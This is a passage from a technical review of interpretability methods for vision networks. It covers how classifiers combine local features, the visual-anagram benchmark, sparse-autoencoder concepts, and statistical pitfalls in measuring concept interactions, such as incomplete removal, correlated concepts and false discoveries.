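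With squares of 17 × 17 pixels, the correct class was among the top five for 80.5% of ImageNet images, about the same as for AlexNet, an early deep network. With squares of 33 × 33 pixels, the figure was 87.6%. A network can thus do well on ImageNet without using the positions of the squares. Brendel and Bethge ran two tests to find out whether ordinary networks work in a similar way.

The scrambling test used a texture-synthesis algorithm, which generates a new image with similar local features in different places. VGG-16, an older convolutional network, correctly classified 90.1% of the original images and 79.4% of the scrambled ones, although people found many of the scrambled images hard to recognize. The algorithm does not work for ResNets or DenseNets, so the test can't compare VGG-16 with these later architectures.

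The masking test asked whether distant parts of an image have separate effects:

1. Divide the image into squares of q × q pixels.
2. In every second row, select every second square. The selected squares cover about a quarter of the image and lie q pixels apart.
3. Replace each selected square with its average colour, one at a time, and add up the changes in the logit.
4. Replace all of them at once and record the change.
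5. Correlate the two results across images.

For a BagNet, the sum equals the joint change if the squares are further apart than its features can reach. VGG-16 showed few interactions between image parts more than 30 pixels apart. Interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks.

The second finding is more secure than the first, because a high correlation does not prove that effects add up. Suppose three squares form an AND, and the logit is k when all three are visible and 0 otherwise, with k varying from image to image. Masking the squares separately gives drops that sum to 3k, while masking them together gives a drop of k. The correlation is 1, even though the sum is three times the joint drop. A low correlation does show that the effects don't add up. Reporting the average difference between the sum and the joint change would avoid the problem.

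Brendel and Bethge also masked the 100 most important squares of 8 × 8 pixels, about an eighth of the image. They chose these squares using heatmaps from either BagNets or attribution methods such as DeepLIFT, which analyses the tested network directly. The table shows the average probability that remained for the network's top class.

| Network | Squares chosen by BagNet-17 | Squares chosen by DeepLIFT |
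|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.151 | 0.162 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.263 | 0.379 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.371 | 0.479 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.326 | 0.423 |

Squares that matter to a BagNet evidently matter to the other networks too. Brendel and Bethge interpret the deeper networks' higher values as a sign that those networks use larger spatial relationships. Redundancy would have the same effect, since a network that can recognize a dog from either its head or its legs loses little when small squares disappear.

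Interaction and sensitivity to arrangement are separate properties. A network could require both a wheel and a window but accept them anywhere in the picture. Another could add up the contributions of its parts but give a wheel more weight near the bottom. Scrambling the picture would then lower the logit even though the parts don't interact. Masking tests for interaction, and scrambling tests for sensitivity to arrangement.

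### The same pieces in a different order

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests whether vision networks use the arrangement of parts, using pairs of images made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, produces both images at once. At each step, it makes a prediction for each order and combines the two.

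The benchmark has 72 image pairs covering nine kinds of animal. A network's configural shape score is the share of pairs in which it recognizes both animals. A network that relies only on which pieces are present gives both images the same label and scores 0. Random guessing scores 1 in 81, or about 1.2%.

| Network | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | labelled images | 61.28% | 5.5% |
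| ViT-B/16 | labelled images | 76.35% | 23.61% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | images without labels | 84.1% | 61.11% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | images with text | 74.96% | 77.78% |

The last three are vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and exchange information between them through a mechanism called attention. ViT-B/16 and the SigLIP model have similar ImageNet accuracy, yet their scores differ by 54 percentage points. The best of the 86 models tested came close to human performance, while ResNet-50 scored 16.67%. Brendel and Bethge's description of classifiers as relying mainly on local features therefore still fits some networks, but it fits the best recent ones poorly.

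The score also differs from the usual measure of shape bias, which is how often a network classifies an image by shape when shape and texture conflict, as in a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Shape bias can rise simply because a network uses texture less. Training on images with altered textures raised shape bias considerably but had little or no effect on the configural score.

With only 72 pairs, each of the three transformer scores has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The images imitate paintings in black on a grey background, and SigLIP may have seen many more paintings and drawings in training than a network trained only on ImageNet photographs. This could account for part of its lead. Testing each network on images in the same style that aren't constrained to share pieces would show how much of the lead comes from familiarity with the style.

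#### Could the seams be enough?

The seams between pieces look different in the two images, so a network might recognize the animals from small features along the seams. The three BagNets control for this because their features can cross a seam but cannot span the whole animal. They scored 2.78%, 1.38% and 5.5%, or two, one and four of the 72 pairs.

This rules out seam features up to 33 pixels wide, the limit of the largest BagNet. But each piece is 64 pixels wide, so a network with somewhat larger features could combine two or three neighbouring pieces without using the whole shape.

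#### Limiting attention

Doshi and colleagues then looked for the layers where DINOv2-B/14 combines distant pieces. The network divides an image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches. They restricted attention in one layer at a time, letting each patch attend either only to patches within one or two steps or only to patches further away. The class token, a summary of the whole image that the classifier uses, could always attend to everything.

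Letting patches attend only to their neighbours lowered the score sharply, most of all in the middle layers, while letting them attend only to distant patches had little or no effect. Losing long-range attention lowered the score less in ViT-B/16. Doshi and colleagues conclude that the middle layers use distant patches to reinterpret each patch.

The two conditions differ in the number of blocked patches as well as in distance. An area with a radius of two steps contains at most 13 patches, so "neighbours only" blocks at least 243 of the 256 patches, while "distant only" blocks no more than 13. Some of the damage could come from the number of blocked patches. Letting each patch attend to only 13 patches scattered over the image would test this. The "distant only" result still shows that no single layer depends much on attention between neighbours.

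*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It splits each patch's activation into an average for its position and a remainder for its content, then measures how much each contributes to attention. DINOv2 combined content with position more than a supervised ViT-B/16 did, and it preserved the image's two-dimensional layout through its middle layers. In the supervised network, the layout had nearly collapsed to one dimension by mid-depth. A network needs both the content and the position of patches to use their arrangement, so the finding fits the scores. However, a comparison of two networks cannot establish the cause.

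#### Harder images

A network with a high anagram score may still fail to recognize shapes under some conditions. In *Semantic Apertures*, Vadaei, Shirian and Sabokrou (2026) cut object-shaped openings into pictures of fogged mirrors, so that an unrelated scene showed through. DINOv2 recognized 55.4% of the shapes when they were black on grey, but 6.1% in the finished pictures. SigLIP2, a successor to SigLIP, fell from 65.1% to 23.1%. Most of the loss occurred when the fog was added, before any unrelated scene appeared.

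Seven image encoders scored between 3.8% and 30.2% on a subset of the finished pictures with ten answers to choose from. People scored about 70%, and the multimodal models gpt-6-luna and gemini-3.8-flash scored 51.6% and 79.3%.

Vadaei and colleagues also scrambled the openings. The correct shape gave more evidence than the scrambled one for the right class, but they caution that this does not isolate the effect of geometry. Their scrambling kept the area of the opening constant but matched its other properties only approximately. The same problem affects any test that cuts up an image, since the cuts add edges.

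### Removing known parts

The anagram score describes a whole network. It doesn't show which concepts the network combines, and the square pieces need not match parts such as legs or ears. Doshi and colleagues note that the benchmark does not directly test how networks build objects from parts. A direct test requires images with known parts that can be removed.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) rendered such images for *FunnyBirds*, a dataset of 50 artificial bird species, each defined by a unique combination of beak, eyes, feet, wings and tail. The training set includes birds with missing parts. When such a bird could belong to several species, all of them count as correct. A test image without a beak therefore resembles images the network was trained on, which avoids a common objection to removal tests.

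The benchmark compares a method's importance scores with how much the logit drops when each part is removed alone. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes a simplified model that processes each part individually. They considered it "not yet sensible" to evaluate explanations beyond individual concepts, because most methods give only one score per part.

The dataset's design makes this assumption doubtful. The 50 species are a random sample from 2,592 possible combinations of parts, so a few parts are usually enough to identify a bird. If the tail is removed, the remaining parts still match only one species about 86% of the time, and if the eyes are removed, about 96%. The parts are therefore largely redundant, and removing one would seldom change an ideal classifier's answer.

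All 24 combinations of network and explanation method predicted the drops poorly. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the methods may be unreliable or that one score per part may oversimplify the network. BagNet had the best overall explanation score, as one would expect if single scores work best when the network adds up its evidence.

The same renderer could measure joint effects without new training. Five parts form only 32 coalitions, so one could render each bird in all 32 versions and calculate the exact interactions and additivity residual. Testing arrangement would take an extra step, because the existing images never show a beak in the wrong place.

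### Looking for arrangement in extracted concepts

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP, a vision transformer trained on images and captions, and traced each feature's activation back to the image patches that caused it. A feature that seemed to stand for an open mouth also needed eyes and a nose. Another, which they call "Despair", was active only when spilled pills appeared with a frowning face, and its highest activation was on an empty patch of floor.

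Such features have already combined several parts, so a removal test at that layer can miss the joint effect. Han and colleagues inspected 100 features per layer and looked for those that activated in a different place from the cause of the activation. These were rare in early layers and reached about 14% at layer 22. Part concepts are therefore probably easier to separate in earlier layers, but these examples only concern which parts occur together, not how they are arranged.

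Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, train one SAE on image patches and another on the whole-image representation. They then learn a matrix C that predicts the global features from the local ones:

global features ≈ ReLU(C × pooled local features + constant).

On Part-ImageNet, a dataset with outlines of object parts, 89.7% of the discovered part–whole links were correct, and they covered 88.9% of the true links. Suppressing the "snake body" feature inside the body's outline lowered the probability of the predicted class by up to 16.7% on average. Suppressing random features had almost no effect.

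Because the local features are pooled, C can only represent which parts belong to an object, so moving the "snake body" activations to another corner of the grid cannot change the prediction. The suppression experiment also calculates its effects through C instead of running the changed patches through CLIP. It therefore shows that the explanation responds sensibly to edits, but not whether CLIP would respond the same way.

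### Combining an image test with a concept test

Neither study moves the parts of an object and then measures how the extracted concepts interact. A combined test could do this as follows:

1. Choose images with known part outlines, or render them.
2. Make two edited versions of each image. In the rearranged version, put parts in the wrong places, for example by exchanging a wheel and a window. In the control, make similar cuts but preserve the arrangement, for example by exchanging the two wheels.
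3. Run the whole network on both versions and compare the logits.
4. Choose a layer where the parts are still separate concepts and nonlinear steps remain above. Without averaging over positions, remove different coalitions from the control image's activation and measure the interactions.
5. Record each concept's coefficients, position by position, in both versions.

Steps 3 and 4 have four possible outcomes.

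| Does rearranging lower the logit? | Do the concepts interact? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | The network adds up the parts wherever they are, like a BagNet. |
| no | yes | The parts are complementary or redundant, but the network accepts them as a jumble. |
| yes | no | Arrangement matters, but not through an interaction of these concepts above the chosen layer. |
| yes | yes | The interaction may depend on arrangement, or the network may have two separate mechanisms. |

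In the first case, single-concept scores are a reasonable summary. In the second, pair scores are useful, and there is no need to describe spatial relations.

In the third case, the coefficients from step 5 help locate the effect. If the "wheel" coefficients are much lower in the rearranged image, the lower layers have already used the arrangement, and the concept test should move to an earlier layer. If the coefficients have only changed places, the upper network may weight each part by its position. This can be checked by running the upper network on activations rebuilt from the concepts alone. If the logit no longer drops when the parts are rearranged, the relevant information is probably in the portion of the activation that the dictionary did not capture.

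The fourth case requires repeating step 4 on the rearranged image. Suppose one network outputs 1 if a wheel and a window are present anywhere, and another outputs 1 only if the window is above the wheel. On the control image, the interaction between the two concepts is 1 in both networks. On the rearranged image, it is still 1 in the first network but 0 in the second.

If the interaction disappears while both concepts stay as active as before, the interaction depends on how those two parts are arranged. If the interaction stays the same, the drop in the logit must come from something else, such as the car's outline. If either coefficient has fallen to nearly zero, the result is inconclusive at this layer, because removing a concept that is hardly present cannot change the output.

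## Telling real interactions from artefacts

Every interaction score compares the network's outputs for several versions of the same activation or image. The comparison can go wrong if concepts are not properly removed, if the dictionary describes them badly, or if the differences are too small to measure. Some of these problems make additive effects look like an interaction, and others hide a real interaction.

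### Incomplete removal and unrealistic activations

In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja argue that tests that delete concepts are unreliable for two reasons. First, setting a concept's coefficient to zero may leave traces of that concept or disturb others. Second, it may produce an activation unlike any that real inputs cause, and a highly nonlinear network can respond unpredictably to such activations. They cite an attack that hid a model's reliance on undesirable features by changing its behaviour only on unrealistic inputs.

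Both problems are worse for pairs, because measuring an interaction means removing two concepts at once. Suppose the network computes an AND of wheel and window as max(0, a + b − 1), and removing a concept leaves a share t of it behind. The output is 1 with both concepts present, t with either one removed, and max(0, 2t − 1) with both removed. For t up to one half, the measured interaction is 1 − 2t. If 30% of each concept remains, the measured interaction is 0.4 instead of 1, and if half or more remains, it is 0.

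Unrealistic activations can create an interaction. Suppose all real photographs show at least two of three car parts (wheel, window and bumper), and on these the network adds one third to its score for each part. Training has not determined its score for a single part. With the bumper present, the interaction between wheel and window is 1 − 2/3 − 2/3 + v(bumper), where v(bumper) is the score for a bumper alone. This is zero if v(bumper) is 1/3, but −1/3 if v(bumper) is 0. In the second case, the wheel and window look redundant because of the score for a bumper alone, which never occurs in real photographs.

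The usual symptom of both problems is a score that changes a lot with the removal rule. Three alternatives to zero are worth trying:

- Replace each removed coefficient with its mean over real images. This often keeps the activation more realistic, but it leaves part of the concept in place, so it can hide an interaction just as traces do. An interaction that survives is more convincing than one that appears only with zeros, but one that vanishes may still be real.
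- Remove only part of each concept, and increase the amount in steps.
- Replace the removed coefficients with those from another real image, and repeat with many images. Use the same replacement image for all the outputs in one comparison. If the network just adds the two concepts, the score is then exactly zero every time. With a different image for each output, even an additive network gives nonzero scores.

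Partial removal also shows where an interaction begins. The table gives the measured interaction for two versions of AND, both starting from a = b = 1.

| Share of both concepts removed | a × b | max(0, a + b − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.06 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

An interaction at 75% removal is unlikely to be an artefact of unrealistic activations if some real images contain both concepts at a quarter of full strength. An interaction that appears only at strengths no real image has needs more evidence.

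### Why interventions are still necessary

Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, SURF, leaves the activation unedited, but it doesn't apply to the layers where concepts can interact. Another way to avoid edits is to record concepts and outputs on many real inputs and look for statistical relationships. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that such data generally cannot determine the effect of an intervention.

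If concept b equals 1 on every prompt, the functions a and a + 10(b − 1) give the same outputs on all the data. But removing b, by setting it to 0, has no effect on the first function and lowers the second by 10. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that, without further assumptions about the network, the data are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign if the average edit points even partly outside the directions in which the observed activations vary.

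The test used SAE features in four language models and eleven tasks, such as recalling capitals and simple addition. A linear probe (here, a regression of the output on a feature's activation at the last token) and the gradient of the output each predicted the effect of removing the feature. The table shows how often each prediction had the right sign, among removals that changed the output.

| Model | Gradient | Probe |
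|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% |

The probe does worse than a coin flip partly because a prediction of zero counts as wrong. Many features are never active at the last token, so the probe predicts zero effect from removing them. This happened with about a third of the selected features in GPT-2 and the two Gemma models. The Llama figures come from only 23 feature-task pairs.

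The probes also greatly exaggerated the size of effects. For the features with the largest probe coefficients, the median coefficient was roughly 130 to 400 times the actual response to a small steering step. Guo and colleagues trace the difference between probe and gradient to three sources:

- The output may curve, so a line fitted across prompts has a different slope from the network's local response.
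- A feature may vary together with other features or token positions that the edit does not change.
- The network may be most sensitive on the same prompts where the edit is largest, which the product of the two averages misses.

A feature that predicts the output well may have little influence on it, which matters when choosing which concepts to test. For the same reason, a product term in a regression on natural images is weak evidence of an interaction inside the network.

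Gradients are much better at predicting single effects, but they cannot replace removing pairs. A gradient prediction for removing two features is always the sum of the two single predictions, so it can never show an interaction. It is also accurate only for small changes. When Guo and colleagues steered at five times a feature's maximum activation, the gradient prediction was far off for most features.

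Their results do not answer the objection about unrealistic activations. The typical steering edit pointed almost entirely outside the span of the observed activations, although each group had at most eleven prompts, which can span no more than ten dimensions. This matters less to someone who plans to steer a model, because they need to know how it responds to that edit, realistic or not. Researchers studying how a classifier recognizes ordinary photographs should give more weight to edits that stay close to real activations.

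### Correlated concepts

Suppose the wheel and the window always occur together, so that their coefficients a and b are both 1 or both 0. Three different functions then agree on every image:

| a, b | a | ab | (a + b)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Real images fill only the first two rows, and only the artificial combinations in the other two can distinguish the functions. Running a trained network on those combinations shows which function it computes. But training never favoured one output over another for them, so an AND may be an accident that affects no real photograph.

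Sobol indices distinguish the three functions when the masks are independent. The problem arises when the perturbations follow the correlations in the data. In the next table, each concept is present in half of the images, and the rate at which the two agree (both present or both absent) varies. Each cell gives a concept's first-order index, then its total-order index.

| How often a and b agree | ab | (a + b)/2 |
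|---|---|---|
| 1/4 of images | 0.14; 0.86 | 0.25; 0.75 |
| 1/2 (independent) | 0.33; 0.67 | 0.50; 0.50 |
| 2/3 | 0.50; 0.50 | 0.67; 0.33 |
| always | 1; 0 | 1; 0 |

The gap between the two indices is zero for an AND when the concepts agree in two thirds of images. For a network that just adds the concepts, the gap is 0.5 when they agree in only a quarter of images. The gap can also be negative, which never happens with independent masks.

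Iooss and Prieur (2017) explain in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* that the first-order index includes effects a variable shares with its correlated partners, while the total-order index counts only what remains once all the other variables are known. When inputs are dependent, a Shapley effect (a variable's Shapley share of the variance) may not lie between the two indices, and it combines interaction with correlation.

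If a and b always occur together, each gets a Shapley effect of one half under all three functions. Owen and Prieur (2016) prove in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* that two variables always get equal effects if each determines the other. They also show that a variable the function ignores can get credit. For example, if the output equals x₁, and x₂ is normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8 to x₁, then x₂ gets 0.8²/2, or 32% of the variance.

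Shapley values of the output have the same difficulty. Interventional Shapley values replace missing features without regard to correlations, while observational ones preserve the correlations. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) recommends the interventional version for explaining a model's prediction and the observational version for discovering relationships in the data. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) draws the same distinction and shows that interventional averaging forces the model to extrapolate where there is little or no training data. The interventional version fits questions about interactions inside a network better, but it needs the checks on unrealistic activations.

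#### Variance decomposition with dependent inputs

Statisticians have tried to extend the Hoeffding decomposition to dependent inputs. Owen and Prieur identify two problems with Stone and Hooker's version. It requires that the data have no "holes", which are combinations of values that never occur even though each value occurs separately. It can also give negative importance to a variable that the function depends on, ranking it below one that the function doesn't depend on.

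Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, prove that a unique decomposition exists under milder conditions. The conditions still exclude cases where one input determines another, such as a wheel that always comes with a window. They define pure interaction effects using Sobol indices, computed as if the inputs were independent but each kept its own distribution. They also define dependence effects, which are all zero only if the inputs are independent.

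Estimating this decomposition from data is hard. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) notes that closed formulas exist for independent inputs but not for dependent ones, and describes an algorithm, TreeHFD, that estimates the pieces with ensembles of decision trees. The pure interaction part is easier to obtain with access to the upper network, because one can separately shuffle each concept's coefficients between images, which makes the concepts independent, and then compute ordinary Sobol indices.

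A practical check is to count how many real images fall into each of the four combinations in the first table. If some images contain a wheel without a window, an analyst can compare the model's outputs for them with those for the artificial combination. If there are none, the interaction is best reported as a response to artificial combinations.

### One concept split in two

An extraction algorithm can split a single concept across two directions. Suppose a wheel concept of strength 1 becomes two coefficients of 0.5, and the upper network computes max(0, u − 0.5), where u is their sum. The output is 0.5 with both halves and 0 with either half or neither. The pair therefore looks like an AND with an interaction of 0.5, although the network only requires enough of the wheel concept. If the output levels off instead, as in min(u, 0.5), either half is enough and the pair looks like an OR.

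Two strongly interacting concepts are likely to be one concept that was split if they rise and fall together, are active in the same places, and get the same name from people. One can check this by merging them into one concept, which is kept or removed as a whole, and recomputing the scores. In the example, the merged concept has an effect of 0.5 and no interaction remains.

Merging two directions removes any interaction between them, including a real one between wheel and window, so it has to be combined with evidence that both directions represent the same concept. One test is to double one coefficient while removing the other. If the directions are two halves of a concept, the total is still 1 and the output stays at 0.5. A change in the output shows that they are not interchangeable, but if it stays the same they may still be different concepts, since max(0, a + b − 1) also depends only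 on the total. The images then have to be checked for cases where one concept appears without the other, as a real wheel can appear without a window.

#### Concepts with several dimensions

A more general remedy is to let a concept be a subspace with several dimensions, so that related directions are removed together. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, find such concepts in two steps:

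1. Group the activations from different image positions by trying to write each one as a combination of a few others. Activations that can be built from one another end up in the same group.
2. Apply PCA to each group, and use the leading directions as the basis of its subspace.

The remainder outside all the subspaces is called the orthogonal complement. Vielhaben and colleagues measured how many concepts it takes to cover half the squared length of a class's weight vector in a ResNet50, averaged over ten ImageNet classes.

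| Method | Concepts needed | Dimensions per concept | Approximate total dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCD | 4.8 | 44.2 | 212 |
| MCD with K-means | 2.7 | 74.7 | 202 |
| PCA | 146.7 | 1 | 147 |

Vielhaben and colleagues suggest that PCA splits single concepts into several. MCD needs far fewer concepts but uses more dimensions in total, so its explanations are shorter, but the comparison doesn't show that its directions are more efficient. Larger subspaces may also merge separate concepts. The K-means version produced broad concepts that were hard to tell apart, and a subspace that contains both wheels and windows would hide any interaction between them.

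*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) proposes HU-MCD, which cuts images into objects and parts with a segmentation model and then groups the segments. In the paper's study, 41 people matched a highlighted image region to one of five concepts, and were right 70% of the time with HU-MCD, 43% with ACE and 31% with MCD. People recognized about half of the MCD concepts, but found the concepts within a class very similar to one another. MCD may therefore still split concepts that people regard as one.

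HU-MCD also tries to reduce artefacts from removing parts of an image. A fill colour is rarely neutral, inpainting can restore what was removed, and the outline of a hole can reveal the object. Grobrügge and colleagues pass the mask through the network along with the image, so that later layers exclude the hidden area. HU-MCD did better than ACE and MCD in deletion tests and matched or beat them in insertion tests.

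Both methods calculate importance only at layers followed by linear steps alone, where concepts cannot interact. Their subspaces can also be found at earlier layers, where one could measure v(S) by removing them and running the layers above. Neither paper tests this, so it is plausible but unproven that using subspaces would remedy false interactions.

### Concepts missing from the dictionary

If a concept's partner is missing from the dictionary, an interaction looks like a single effect that varies between images. Suppose the network's output depends on a wheel and a window appearing together, but the dictionary contains only the wheel. Subtracting the wheel from the real activation leaves the window in place, so the output falls by 1 in images with a window and by 0 in the others. Within each image, the additivity residual looks normal.

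Kumar and Ahuja point out that MCD and HU-MCD account for the full logit only by including a remainder that cannot be shown to users. This remainder can contain the missing partner. One can check this directly by treating the remainder as one more concept, keeping or removing it along with the others, and computing its interaction with each of them. In the example, its interaction with the wheel is 1 in images with a window. The next step is to compare images where the wheel has a large effect with images where it has a small one, and look for what differs. The images should have similar wheel coefficients, because an effect can also vary when the output levels off.

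Gao and Chen (2024), in *MCCE*, show that missing concepts can also bias the estimated effects of the known ones. Their method extracts "pseudo-concepts" from the model's hidden states, makes them orthogonal to the known concepts, and fits a linear formula to both. They tested it on restaurant reviews that people had rewritten to change one of four concepts: food, service, noise or ambiance. The rewrites let them compare predicted and actual changes in a model's output.

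With two of the four concepts withheld, the formula's error for the language model BERT was 1.02 with pseudo-concepts and 1.29 without them. But in an ordinary least-squares fit, adding variables exactly orthogonal to the existing ones leaves the existing coefficients unchanged. The lower error may therefore come from better predictions of each review's output rather than less biased estimates of the concepts' effects. The formula is also linear, so it has no term for a hidden concept that switches a known concept's effect on or off.

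### Noise and false discoveries

A score computed from four runs of a fixed network has rounding error but no sampling error. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Rounding four logits of about 20 can therefore shift an interaction by up to 0.25. Running the upper network in 32-bit precision removes most of this error.

Rounding matters most when the output hardly varies. If an additive function has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the rounding noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the residual is 0.2 even though there is no interaction. This is another reason to report the output variance.

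Testing many pairs creates false discoveries. With 25 concepts there are 300 pairs, so testing each across images at the 5% level would produce about 15 false positives if none interacted. The largest of 300 noise scores will typically be about three standard errors from zero. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Guo and colleagues use to select features, limits the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted pairs. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one at most 0.05 times its rank divided by 300, and accepts all pairs up to that point.

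The highest scores also tend to be overestimates, and choosing pairs on one set of images and measuring them on another helps correct for this. Guo and colleagues selected features on 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on 1,755 others, and they state which analyses they planned in advance. If sampling new coalitions for the same image changes the sign of a pair's score, the sample was too small.

Researchers can test the whole procedure by repeating the analysis with random directions that change the activation by a similar amount, or with matched rotations like those Ma and colleagues used. If these controls interact just as strongly, the original scores are poor evidence about wheels and windows.

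The other control plants interactions of known size:

1. Choose some pairs of concepts at random.
2. Whenever a coalition contains both members of a chosen pair, add a fixed amount k to the network's measured output. Use negative values of k as well, to imitate redundancy.
3. Run the complete analysis, including any sampling, filtering and correction for multiple tests.
4. Repeat with different values of k, and record how many planted pairs the analysis finds.

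We can measure false positives by replacing the network's outputs with those of its best additive explanation, adding noise of realistic size and running the analysis again. The additive explanation contains no interactions, so any that the analysis finds are false. We can also plant interactions of known size to test which ones the analysis detects. If it finds nearly all of those of size 0.5 but few of size 0.1, finding none in the real network rules out pair interactions of about 0.5 or more, but not weaker ones.
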